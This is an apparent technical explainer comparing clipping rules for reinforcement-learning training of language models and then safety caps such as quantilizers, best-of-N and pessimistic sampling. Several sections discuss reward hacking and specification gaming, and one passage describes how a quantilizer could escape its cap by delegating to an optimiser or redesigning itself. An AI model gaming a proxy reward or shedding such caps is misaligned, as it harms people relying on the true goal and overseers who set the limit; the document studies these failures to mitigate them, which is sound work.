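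BandPO's limits do not keep the KL divergence of the whole distribution within δ, because each limit assumes that a single token uses all of δ. If 100 tokens each have probability 0.01, ten of them could rise to 0.078 while the other 90 shrink to make room, and every ratio would be inside its limits. The KL divergence would be about 1.06, more than 20 times δ.

BandPO and RIPO both did well in their developers' own tests. BandPO beat GRPO by 2.4 to 4.4 points on four models, and Clip-Higher by 0.8 to 3.1. When Li, Wang and colleagues loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match Clip-Higher, accuracy fell on all four models, so tighter limits on common tokens seem to matter as well as looser limits on rare ones. On an 8-billion-parameter model, RIPO averaged 38.5% across seven contests, compared with 28.5% for GRPO and 30.6% for DAPO.

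DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) limits the absolute change in a token's probability, so probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 can rise by the same amount. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested DPPO by training a small model on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve. Under PPO the reward rose and then collapsed, while under DPPO it stayed stable. But DPPO's limit didn't make up for bad advantages. When the advantages relied on a second network's predictions of the reward, training became unstable until they improved that network.

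### Clipping the weight and keeping the gradient

PPO ignores a good token once its ratio passes the upper limit. In a long text, the ignored tokens may be the ones that mattered. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization), which clips the ratio, treats the result as a constant weight, and keeps every token's gradient:

$$\text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon_{low},\,1+\epsilon_{high})\;A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

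The MiniMax team tuned only the upper limit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

CISPO also limits the gradient from bad actions with large ratios, which PPO leaves unbounded. If a bad token has become 50 times as likely, PPO multiplies its gradient by 50, and dual clipping discards the gradient. CISPO with a cap of 3 multiplies the gradient by 3, so the sample still makes the token less likely but can't dominate the batch.

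CISPO's drawback is that it keeps raising the probability of a good token however far the ratio has already moved. It limits how much a sample can influence the policy, but not how far the policy can move. In tests by Cai and colleagues on six contests, GPPO, another method that keeps the gradients of clipped tokens, gained between 0 and 6.8 points over GRPO. RIPO, which does stop pushing tokens beyond a limit, gained more on all six.

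### Training without clipping

Çağatan and colleagues argue for removing the clip altogether. Their method, CFPO (clipping-free policy optimization), maximises

$$rA-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2$$

for each token. With ε = 0.2, the penalty pulls a good token's ratio back towards 1.2 once it has passed that point.

One study used GRPO and CFPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, varying how many times training reused each batch. GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most set-ups. CFPO stayed stable for longer and reached similar final accuracy, although its reward rose more slowly at first. The study also trained a Llama model on a learned preference score. The model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 59.6% to 47.0% after training with a clipped method, and to 55.6% after CFPO. Other language models rated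 the two trained models about equally good. CFPO may have lowered the instruction-following score less because it changes the policy more cautiously.

CFPO's squared penalty makes its gradient very large for outliers. For a bad token at a ratio of 50, the gradient is 246 times as large as PPO's, which is already 50 times the normal size. CFPO therefore needs a cap on the ratio or on the length of the whole gradient wherever the data are old or the probabilities unreliable. It also treats rare tokens just as PPO does, because its target for a good token is still 1.2 times the old probability.

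A simpler way to avoid clipping is to take one gradient step per batch and then generate new text. All ratios are then 1, apart from deviations caused by the software, and GRPO and CFPO give the same update. This requires much more generation, which is slow for long responses.

### One ratio for the whole response

If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.2, the whole text has become about 83 million times as likely. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens makes the text about 21,000 times as likely, and a per-token limit of 1.2 would not clip any of those ratios.

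GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a 2025 method, replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean. For a response of T tokens, *HISPO* (2026) gives it as

$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO clips s and gives every token in the response the same weight. The clipping interval has to be very narrow because averaging over a long text brings s close to 1. Li, Wu and colleagues use limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004.

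Averaging reduces the effect of a single outlier token. In a 1,000-token response, one ratio of 50 raises s from 1 to only 1.004. That is still above the upper limit, so if the response was good, GSPO discards all 1,000 tokens. If another token has a ratio of 0.02, the two cancel and neither triggers clipping. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a shared ratio makes it harder to credit each token correctly and that GSPO's tight limits can slow learning.

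*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO with the weight s removed and the clipping kept. A 30-billion-parameter model learned about equally well, because a response inside the clipping limits has a weight within 0.04% of 1, and removing the weight therefore changes almost nothing.

GSPO's limit is the same for an easy prompt and a hard one. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, found that ratios moved fastest on rare correct answers, which have the largest advantages. They widen the upper limit when few responses in a group are correct. If c of k responses are correct, the margin above 1 is

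$$\epsilon_{low}+(\epsilon_{max}-\epsilon_{low})\,\frac{k-c}{k-1}$$

In the settings used for a small maths model, the margin is 0.003 when all eight responses are correct and 0.005 when only one is. Switching from a fixed margin of 0.005 to this varying one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.2% to 17.9%, but raised the average over six maths tests only from 37.7% to 37.9%.

### Cumulative ratios

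The theoretically correct weight for a token lies between GRPO's and that of the whole text. GRPO corrects for how likely the token is after the text before it, but ignores whether the new policy would have written that text. The correction for both is the product of the ratios so far:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}r_k$$

The weight for the token at position t should be the product of the ratios up to and including t. The ratios of later tokens average 1 under the old policy, so including them would only add noise. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that this weight is unbiased and has lower variance than the ratio of the whole text. Its variance can still be very large. If the ratios are independent and the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 at each token, the variance is 1.01ᵗ − 1, which is 1.7 at the 100th token and about 21,000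 at the 1,000th.

Their method, CTPO (cumulative token policy optimization), therefore clips ρ, with limits that widen along the text:

$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\le\rho_t\le e^{0.05\sqrt t}$$

The square root arises because the standard deviation of a sum of independent changes grows as √t. Measurements during training followed that curve closely. A fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones, while the widening range clipped 5% to 10% throughout.

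CTPO averaged 51.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model on four contests in which models could run Python code, compared with 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%, respectively. Replacing the widening limits with fixed ones lowered the larger model's average by 3.1 points, but about three-quarters of that drop came from a single contest. The proof also assumes a correct advantage for each token, whereas the algorithm gives every token the score of the whole response.

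Li, Wu and colleagues derive the limits for EPIC from the KL divergence instead. The average of ρ − 1 − ln ρ over the old policy's texts is exactly the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of the first t tokens. At each position, EPIC adds up the log ratios and finds the two solutions of

$$\rho-1-\ln\rho=\frac{t\,\delta}{\bar p_t}$$

where p̄ₜ is the geometric mean of the old probabilities so far. The lower limit uses a δ of 0.0005 and the upper one 0.002. To avoid spikes in the gradient, EPIC then weights the token by the t-th root of ρ, so it uses the exact ratio to decide what to clip but not to weight what remains.

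The next table compares the highest ratio each upper limit allows for a whole text. For EPIC, it assumes a mean probability of 0.8.

| Rule | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 on each token | 8 × 10⁷ | 10⁷⁹ | 10⁷⁹² |
| GSPO, 1.0004 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| CTPO | 1.6 | 4.9 | 148 |
| EPIC | 1.9 | 5.1 | 29 |

CTPO and EPIC also discard less of a good response than GSPO. If the 900th of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 50 and the others have a ratio of 1, CTPO and EPIC both keep the gradients of the first 899 tokens.

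### Different probabilities in generation and training

Training systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two do their arithmetic differently, so they can assign different probabilities to a token even when they run the same model. If the generator assigns a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer assigns it 0.01, the ratio is 10 before any learning. Large systems also keep generating text with an older copy of the model while training continues.

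The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token and so greatly change the token's probability.

A program can hide the mismatch by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software. The ratios then start at 1, but the text still comes from a different distribution. Truncated importance sampling corrects for the difference up to a cap C:

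$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_{train}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{gen}(a\mid s)},\,C\right)$$

With C = 2, the token above gets a weight of 2 instead of 10, at the price of the usual bias.

*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes three ways to use such weights. The first clips each token's weight, as CISPO does. The second keeps the full correction for the generator and applies PPO's clipping separately, to a ratio measured from a recent copy of the model in the training software. This separates the model's drift since that copy from the mismatch between the generator and the training software. The third computes one ratio for the whole response and either rejects the response or keeps it with its ratio unchanged, which is risky for long responses. If the software shifts each token's log ratio at random by about 0.02, the total over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 2, so ratios of 7 or one-seventh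 would be common.

For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which subnetworks handled each token and reuses them in training. In tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, replay raised the average score of GRPO with Clip-Higher from 34.0% to between 36.4% and 36.8%. EPIC reached 38.1% without replay and used at least 77% less memory in the process that coordinates training. Routing replay removes a cause of outlier ratios, while truncated weights only limit the effect of those ratios, so a system with enough memory can use both.

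### Signs that a limit is wrong

Tight limits keep rare tokens from becoming more likely, and loose limits let noisy updates badly damage the policy. Li, Wang and colleagues tested BandPO on two models and found that average accuracy fell on both when they tightened δ from 0.05 to 0.03 and also when they loosened it to 0.10. The smaller model was more sensitive to these changes.

| Measurement | Limits too tight | Limits too loose |
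|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Drops quickly towards zero | Keeps climbing, or jumps as the reward collapses |
| Clipped tokens | Many are rare tokens stopped at the upper limit | The share rises as training reuses a batch |
| Largest ratios | Stay close to the limits | Grow from one update to the next |
| Accuracy | Success over many attempts falls first | Drops suddenly |

A moderate fall in entropy is normal, since a model that learns the right answer should become more certain of it. Under RIPO, entropy fell at first and then levelled off. A fall to almost zero is a warning sign. GRPO's entropy ended at about 0.02, compared with 0.2 for BandPO in the same test. Entropy can also rise too far. When Cai and colleagues gave RIPO a much larger budget for increases than for decreases, entropy rose uncontrollably and the reward collapsed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was below 29%, against 43.8% with equal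 budgets.

The total share of clipped tokens is a poor measure of how clipping affects training. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO, yet its entropy was as steady as with Clip-Higher, which clipped half as many. The difference was in which tokens were clipped. Under the fixed limits of GRPO and Clip-Higher, about 20% of all clipping occurred at the upper limit on tokens with probability below 0.2, and this share reached 60% in GRPO's first 50 steps. Under BandPO it was close to zero. Logging clipped tokens by probability, and by position for long texts, is therefore useful.

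The largest and smallest ratios are most informative before the first update on a batch. Any ratio far from 1 at that point must come from the software or from old data, and changing the clip range won't remove the cause. Later in the batch, the largest ratios show how far the policy has moved.

A model's accuracy on a single attempt may not reveal a loss of exploration. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the share of AIME 2024 problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts collapsed after about 1,000 training steps under fixed clipping limits, most clearly when the limits were symmetric.

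### Rankings that conflict

The published comparisons disagree about which method is best. The table gives average accuracy on maths contests, which differ from column to column.

| Method | Cai and colleagues, 8B model | Zhang and colleagues, 14B model with Python | Li, Wu and colleagues, 30B mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.5% | 54.6% | 28.7% |
| DAPO | 30.6% | – | 35.5% |
| GSPO | 32.1% | 55.5% | 32.8% |
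| RIPO | 38.5% | – | 33.0% |
| CTPO | – | 58.8% | 34.0% |
| EPIC | – | – | 39.3% |

Each team's method ranks first in that team's own test. RIPO beat DAPO by 8 points in the first column and lost to it by 2.5 in the last, even though Cai worked on both studies. Part of the reason may be that the rival methods in the last test ran with their published default limits, which may not suit the mixture-of-experts model used there. Li, Wu and colleagues also reported each run's score at its best checkpoint, which they chose using the test problems themselves. This inflates every score (the optimizer's curse) and favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

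Developers haven't settled on one method either. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the 2026 models Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet used GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 kept GRPO's per-token limits.

GRPO with symmetric limits came last in all three columns, so the evidence for replacing it is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Clip-Higher is the easiest replacement to try because it changes only one number. If rare tokens still stop at the upper limit, BandPO or RIPO addresses that directly. If long responses drift even though every token stays inside its interval, a limit on the cumulative ratio is the better choice.

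## Capping departures from a trusted policy: quantilizers and best-of-N

A ratio cap against a fixed trusted policy stays in place during training, unlike PPO's limits, which drift. Setting one requires knowing only that the trusted policy seldom takes harmful actions, not which actions are harmful. A quantilizer enforces such a cap exactly. Best-of-N sampling, which developers already use to improve language models' answers, also enforces a cap, but one that loosens as N grows.

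### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks the trusted policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With π₀ for the trusted policy, the quantilizer's probabilities are

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{above the threshold}\\ \text{whatever remains} & \text{at the threshold}\\ 0 & \text{below the threshold}\end{cases}$$

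The threshold is the action at which the running total of the trusted policy's probabilities, counted from the best-scoring action down, reaches q. In the three-action example with q = 0.2, the quantilizer takes the harmful action with probability 0.005, the good one with 0.495 and the ordinary one with 0.5. The quantilizer is the same as the trusted policy when q = 1, and as q approaches zero it approaches a policy that always takes the best-scoring action the trusted policy could take.

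MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. The system might score well by causing another fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. If the trusted policy copies what human researchers do, it would almost never choose this plan, and a quantilizer can multiply the plan's probability by at most 1/q. Top-p sampling also limits this increase, to a factor of 1/p, but it ranks tokens by likelihood instead of proxy reward.

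### What the cap guarantees

Every action above the threshold has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1/q. The action at the threshold has at most that, because only part of its probability falls inside the top fraction. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c]$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most ten times the trusted policy's expected harm, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This bound holds without anyone having to specify the harm, so it covers lost money, injuries and harms that the designers never thought of.

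Taylor also proved that no other policy gets more proxy reward under the same guarantee. Suppose a designer requires the expected cost to be at most 1/q times the trusted policy's for every non-negative cost. One such cost is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, which gives the requirement π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to a ratio cap on every action. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under this cap by raising the probability of the best-scoring action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

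The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about which actions are costly. A designer who knows that a particular action is harmful should forbid it. The theorem also applies to only one decision at a time, and it does not guarantee that the trusted policy's own expected cost is tolerable.

### The three-action example with q = 0.1

The harmful and good actions together have a probability of 0.1 under the trusted policy, so they make up the top tenth. The quantilizer takes the harmful action with probability 0.01 and the good one with probability 0.99. The quantilizer's true value is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01H, or 1.98 − 0.01H, compared with 1.098 − 0.001H for the trusted policy.

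The quantilizer is better than the trusted policy only when H is below 98. When H is 20, the quantilizer is worth 1.78 and the trusted policy 1.08. When H is 1,000, the quantilizer is worth −8.02 and the trusted policy 0.10. The guarantee holds in both cases, since the expected harm rises exactly tenfold. But when H is 1,000, the trusted policy's expected harm already cancels most of its benefit, and ten times that harm far outweighs the quantilizer's benefit. A ratio cap is therefore only useful together with an estimate of how much harm the trusted policy already does.

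### When imitation or plain optimisation is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden effect, which is the loss or gain that the proxy leaves out. The trusted policy comes from human demonstrations, and its average hidden loss is at most k. Which policy has the best guaranteed true reward depends on how large the hidden effects can be.

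| Hidden effects | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of at most c, unlimited losses | Quantilizer | Its average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Losses of at most c, unlimited gains | Optimisation or imitation | Highest proxy reward − c, or the trusted policy's average − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitation | The trusted policy's average proxy reward − k |

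Taylor's original setting is the top row with c = 0. In the three-action example with H = 20, the only hidden effect is a loss of 30 on the harmful action, so k is 0.03. The guarantee for q = 0.1 is 2.08 − 0.3 = 1.78, which is exactly what the quantilizer achieves.

Hidden gains weaken the guarantee quickly. Suppose a trusted technician usually backs up the data before a repair, and the proxy counts only repairs completed per hour. The technician's fastest tenth of days may be the days without backups. If a backup is worth c, the guarantee for q = 0.1 falls by 9c. If hidden gains are unlimited, a quantilizer could drop every action that has one and keep the actions with hidden losses, so its only guarantee comes from a limit on losses. If only losses are limited, always taking the action with the highest proxy reward gives a better guarantee than quantilizing, because both policies may forgo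 the hidden gains but quantilizing may also give up some proxy reward.

MIRI notes the same weakness, saying that quantilizers behave poorly when the trusted policy's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If half of a trader's decisions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and half a hidden loss of 1,000, the trader breaks even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that uses this trader as its trusted policy might select only the losses. Quantilizers therefore suit narrow tasks in which the proxy misses occasional harms but few large benefits.

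### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising the proxy goes wrong.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Result of maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | The car stays on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | The robot leans forward and falls over |
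| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | The ball bounces between two bumpers indefinitely |

For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. On all three tasks the quantilizers earned more true reward than an agent trained to maximise the proxy.

The quantilizers did less well against a network that imitated all the demonstrations. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, and those with larger q were about the same. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks. It outperformed the proxy maximiser on all three, but it outperformed imitation only on Hopper.

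Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden effect can't be positive, so the theoretical case for the quantilizer is strongest there. The quantilizer's failure on this task probably has more to do with training than with the theorem. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. A trained network also only approximates the distribution it imitates, so it can give a high probability to actions that the demonstrators almost never took. Carey's networks therefore did not strictly enforce the cap. Drawing actions from the trusted policy and then choosing among them avoids this problem.

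### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses from the trusted policy and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return a particular response only if that response is among the N draws, and the probability of this is at most N times the response's probability under the trusted policy. The likelihood ratio between best-of-N and the trusted policy is therefore at most N. The same bound holds for any rule that picks one of the N draws, even a bad one.

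In the three-action example with N = 10, the chance of drawing the harmful action at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%. The chance that all ten draws are ordinary is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

| Policy | Harmful action | Ordinary action | True value, H = 20 | True value, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.1% | 90% | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0% | 1.78 | −8.02 |
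| Best-of-10 | 1% | 35% | 1.43 | −8.32 |
| Proxy maximiser | 100% | 0% | −20 | −1,000 |

Best-of-10 carries almost the same risk as the quantilizer but gains less, because a third of the time none of its ten responses is better than an ordinary action. Drawing more responses makes this rarer but also makes the harmful action more likely to appear. With H = 20, the true value peaks at 1.47 when N is 15, which is still below the quantilizer's value, then falls to −0.09 when N is 100 and −11.9 when N is 1,000.

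Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, keep the benefit of many draws with a simple procedure that draws N responses and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. Each draw has at most an M/N chance of being returned, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds M, however large N is. As N grows, the result approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With 1,000 draws, this procedure with M = 10 is worth about 1.74 in the example, while best-of-N is worth −11.9.

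Anyone who can run best-of-N on a language model can run this version of the quantilizer by changing one line of code. The GreaterWrong forum page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a buildable design, but for language models that description is out of date.

Sriraman and Block also defend ordinary best-of-N. They judge a policy by its win rate, or how often its response is better than one from the trusted policy. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that picks from sampled responses, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their version matches it without a limit on N, though M still needs tuning.

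Win rate is a poor measure for outlier decisions because it counts every loss equally. The quantilizer in the example has a win rate of 94% whether H is 20 or 1,000. Win rate is a natural measure when the worst outcome is mild, such as a dull answer from a chatbot.

### Why large N ends in overoptimisation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the expected true reward instead. They compare best-of-N with some better policy π* and call the shortfall the regret. Two quantities determine how large it can be:

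- ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on responses from the trusted policy.
- C, the coverage coefficient, is the average likelihood ratio of π* to the trusted policy, taken over π*'s responses. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, and it is large when the trusted policy rarely gives the responses that π* prefers.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is large enough relative to C, the regret is at most a constant times

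$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The fraction shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The square root grows because the ratio cap allows a response to become up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected responses can be as high as Nε² and the average error as high as √(Nε²). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, this bound on the average error is 0.05 for a single draw, 0.5 for 100 draws and 1 for 400. A bound of 1 covers the full range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

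A growing bound on regret doesn't prove that performance declines, so Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret does grow like √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. In these cases, the proxy is accurate on typical responses and wrong on rare ones, which best-of-N seldom draws when N is small.

They also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing among samples. For any such method there is a true reward, a proxy with error ε and a better policy π* for which the regret is at least

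$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$$

With C = 16 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.05. No selection rule can remove this loss, because the samples and their scores don't contain the information needed to avoid it, so removing it requires a more accurate proxy or a better trusted policy.

Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have much higher regret than the general limit, because in the worst case its regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Making the proxy 1,000 times as accurate lowers the limit 1,000-fold but best-of-N's worst-case regret only 100-fold. The gap closes when π* has no response with an extreme likelihood ratio, which is usually the case when answers are either right or wrong. For example, if the trusted policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, a policy that gives only the trusted policy's correct answers is 4 times as likely to give each of them.

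### Finding the peak

Since true reward often rises with N and then falls, a developer can measure it at several values of N and choose the one where it is highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this value the hacking threshold and gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds it from outputs scored on both proxy and true reward.

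They support the search with a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as N changes. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-N then rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 50 and rises again to 0.99 at N = 5,000. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when the proxy gets steadily worse towards the top of its range, but measurements at small N can't establish what happens at large N.

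Outlier decisions make the measurement harder. In the three-action example, best-of-15 takes the harmful action 1.5% of the time, so a 50-prompt test has about a 47% chance of missing it. A developer who saw no harm would raise N further.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' own method, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It aims to sample from

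$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ drop out. Above λ, the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score, up to a maximum of (R − λ)/β.

The procedure has two stages:

1. Draw N responses and find the λ at which their average weight, max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), equals 1.
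2. Draw new responses one at a time and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the maximum weight. Return the first response accepted. If none of N responses passes, return one more draw from the trusted policy.

Best-of-N compares all its draws and keeps the highest score, so every extra draw makes the selection more extreme. Rejection sampling stops at the first acceptance. Once N is large enough for an acceptance to be nearly certain, raising it further changes almost nothing. The regret is then at most a constant times

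$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

N doesn't appear in this bound. A large β reduces reward by keeping the policy too close to the trusted one, while a small β gives the proxy's errors more influence over its choices. Setting β to ε/√C makes the three terms equal and brings the regret within a constant factor of the general limit. In practice nobody knows ε or C exactly, so developers have to tune β.

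Huang and colleagues tested pessimism with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on three sets of exam-style questions with four reward models. They gave best-of-N a fixed 8,192 draws and used the best β for pessimism. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations, although many differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw and pessimism raised it by 0.9%.

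This comparison favours pessimism because only pessimism was tuned. Sriraman and Block write that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. Block worked on both studies. The practical advantage of pessimism is that a bad choice of N hurts performance less.

Pessimism is also more sensitive than a quantilizer to the size of the proxy's errors. In the three-action example, the pessimistic policy with β = 1 takes the harmful action 1% of the time, as the quantilizer does. But it takes the good action only 19% of the time, because an action's weight rises with its score, and the harmful action scores 10 while the good action scores 2. With H = 20, the pessimistic policy is worth 0.98, less than the trusted policy, and no other β beats the trusted policy either. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a proxy that is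 wrong by 30 on one action has a large mean squared error even if the action is rare. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so raising the top action's score further doesn't change how often the quantilizer takes it.

### Penalising unusual responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including good ones. They keep best-of-N but subtract a penalty from each response's score. The penalty is the squared error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it has seen, so they receive a larger penalty.

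The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a network trained only on GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

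The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave the best results. The reward model evidently ranked responses poorly on those tests, and the penalty only partly corrected for this. The method's cap is no tighter than N, so it gives no extra protection against a harmful action that the network rates as typical.

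Random noise can also keep the top-scoring response from always being chosen. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds noise to every score before choosing, mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With the type of noise it uses, higher-scoring responses are still more likely to be chosen. In tests with two language models and four reward models, accuracy did not decline as the number of draws grew. The paper also adds noise to inference-time pessimism, and that version did as well or better at the same level of privacy.

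### The few-bits objection

Choosing one of 2ⁿ options takes n bits of information. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 therefore performs about as well as an optimiser that can act only by sending a ten-bit message. Critics conclude that quantilizers are just a way of restricting an optimiser's output, and that a capable optimiser could do great harm with a short message, such as one that starts a dangerous program.

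The equivalence holds if the trusted policy gives every short instruction a substantial probability. If a ten-bit instruction has a probability of 1/1,024, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 may choose it every time. But a trusted policy that copies careful people might send the dangerous instruction once in a billion decisions, however short the instruction is. The quantilizer would then send it at most about once in a million. Its safety therefore depends on how likely the trusted policy is to send dangerous instructions, which can't be read from the number of bits because that measures only how strongly the quantilizer selects.

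Weak selection can also be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, there is a proxy that improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem doesn't identify the right limit for a given proxy.

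### Harmful plans in the top fraction

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. However, a quantilizer picks only from the top-scoring fraction of plans, and harmful plans may be concentrated there because they score well. The three-action example with H = 20 shows the effect of narrowing that fraction.

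| q | Harmful action | Average proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −20 |

The proxy reward improves at every step, so a developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning. *Embedded Agency* makes the same criticism, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The guarantee holds throughout, but at q = 0.001 it permits a thousandfold increase in harm.

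One fix is to exclude the highest-scoring actions as well. In the example, dropping the top 0.1% removes the harmful action and leaves a policy worth nearly 2, whatever H is. This helps if the designer has reason to believe that the proxy's errors are concentrated at the top, as they often are after strong selection. Otherwise, the harmful action could just as well rank just below the cutoff, and the cut would only lower the proxy reward.

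A quantilizer's safety also depends on how engineers represent the trusted policy. Suppose a planning program lists 1,000 candidate plans and the quantilizer treats them as equally likely. If 200 of them are small variations on one dangerous plan with a high score, they fill the top tenth, from which the quantilizer samples. If the trusted policy instead gives the dangerous plan a small fixed probability, the variations share that probability, however many there are.

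A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximiser, for example by writing and running an optimisation program. MIRI replies that the trusted policy would rarely do this, so the quantilizer would rarely do it either. This argument is weaker if the trusted policy routinely writes optimisation software. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers, so the system may lose the cap if it redesigns itself.

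### Repeated decisions

In the three-action example, the quantilizer has a 1% chance of causing harm on each decision, so over 100 decisions it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of causing harm at least once. The trusted policy has a 9.5% chance. With H = 20, the quantilizer still earns more on average over the 100 decisions, 178 compared with 108, provided that the owner can absorb each loss. If a single harmful action would end the business, the business has a 37% chance of surviving all 100 decisions under the quantilizer and a 90% chance under the trusted policy.

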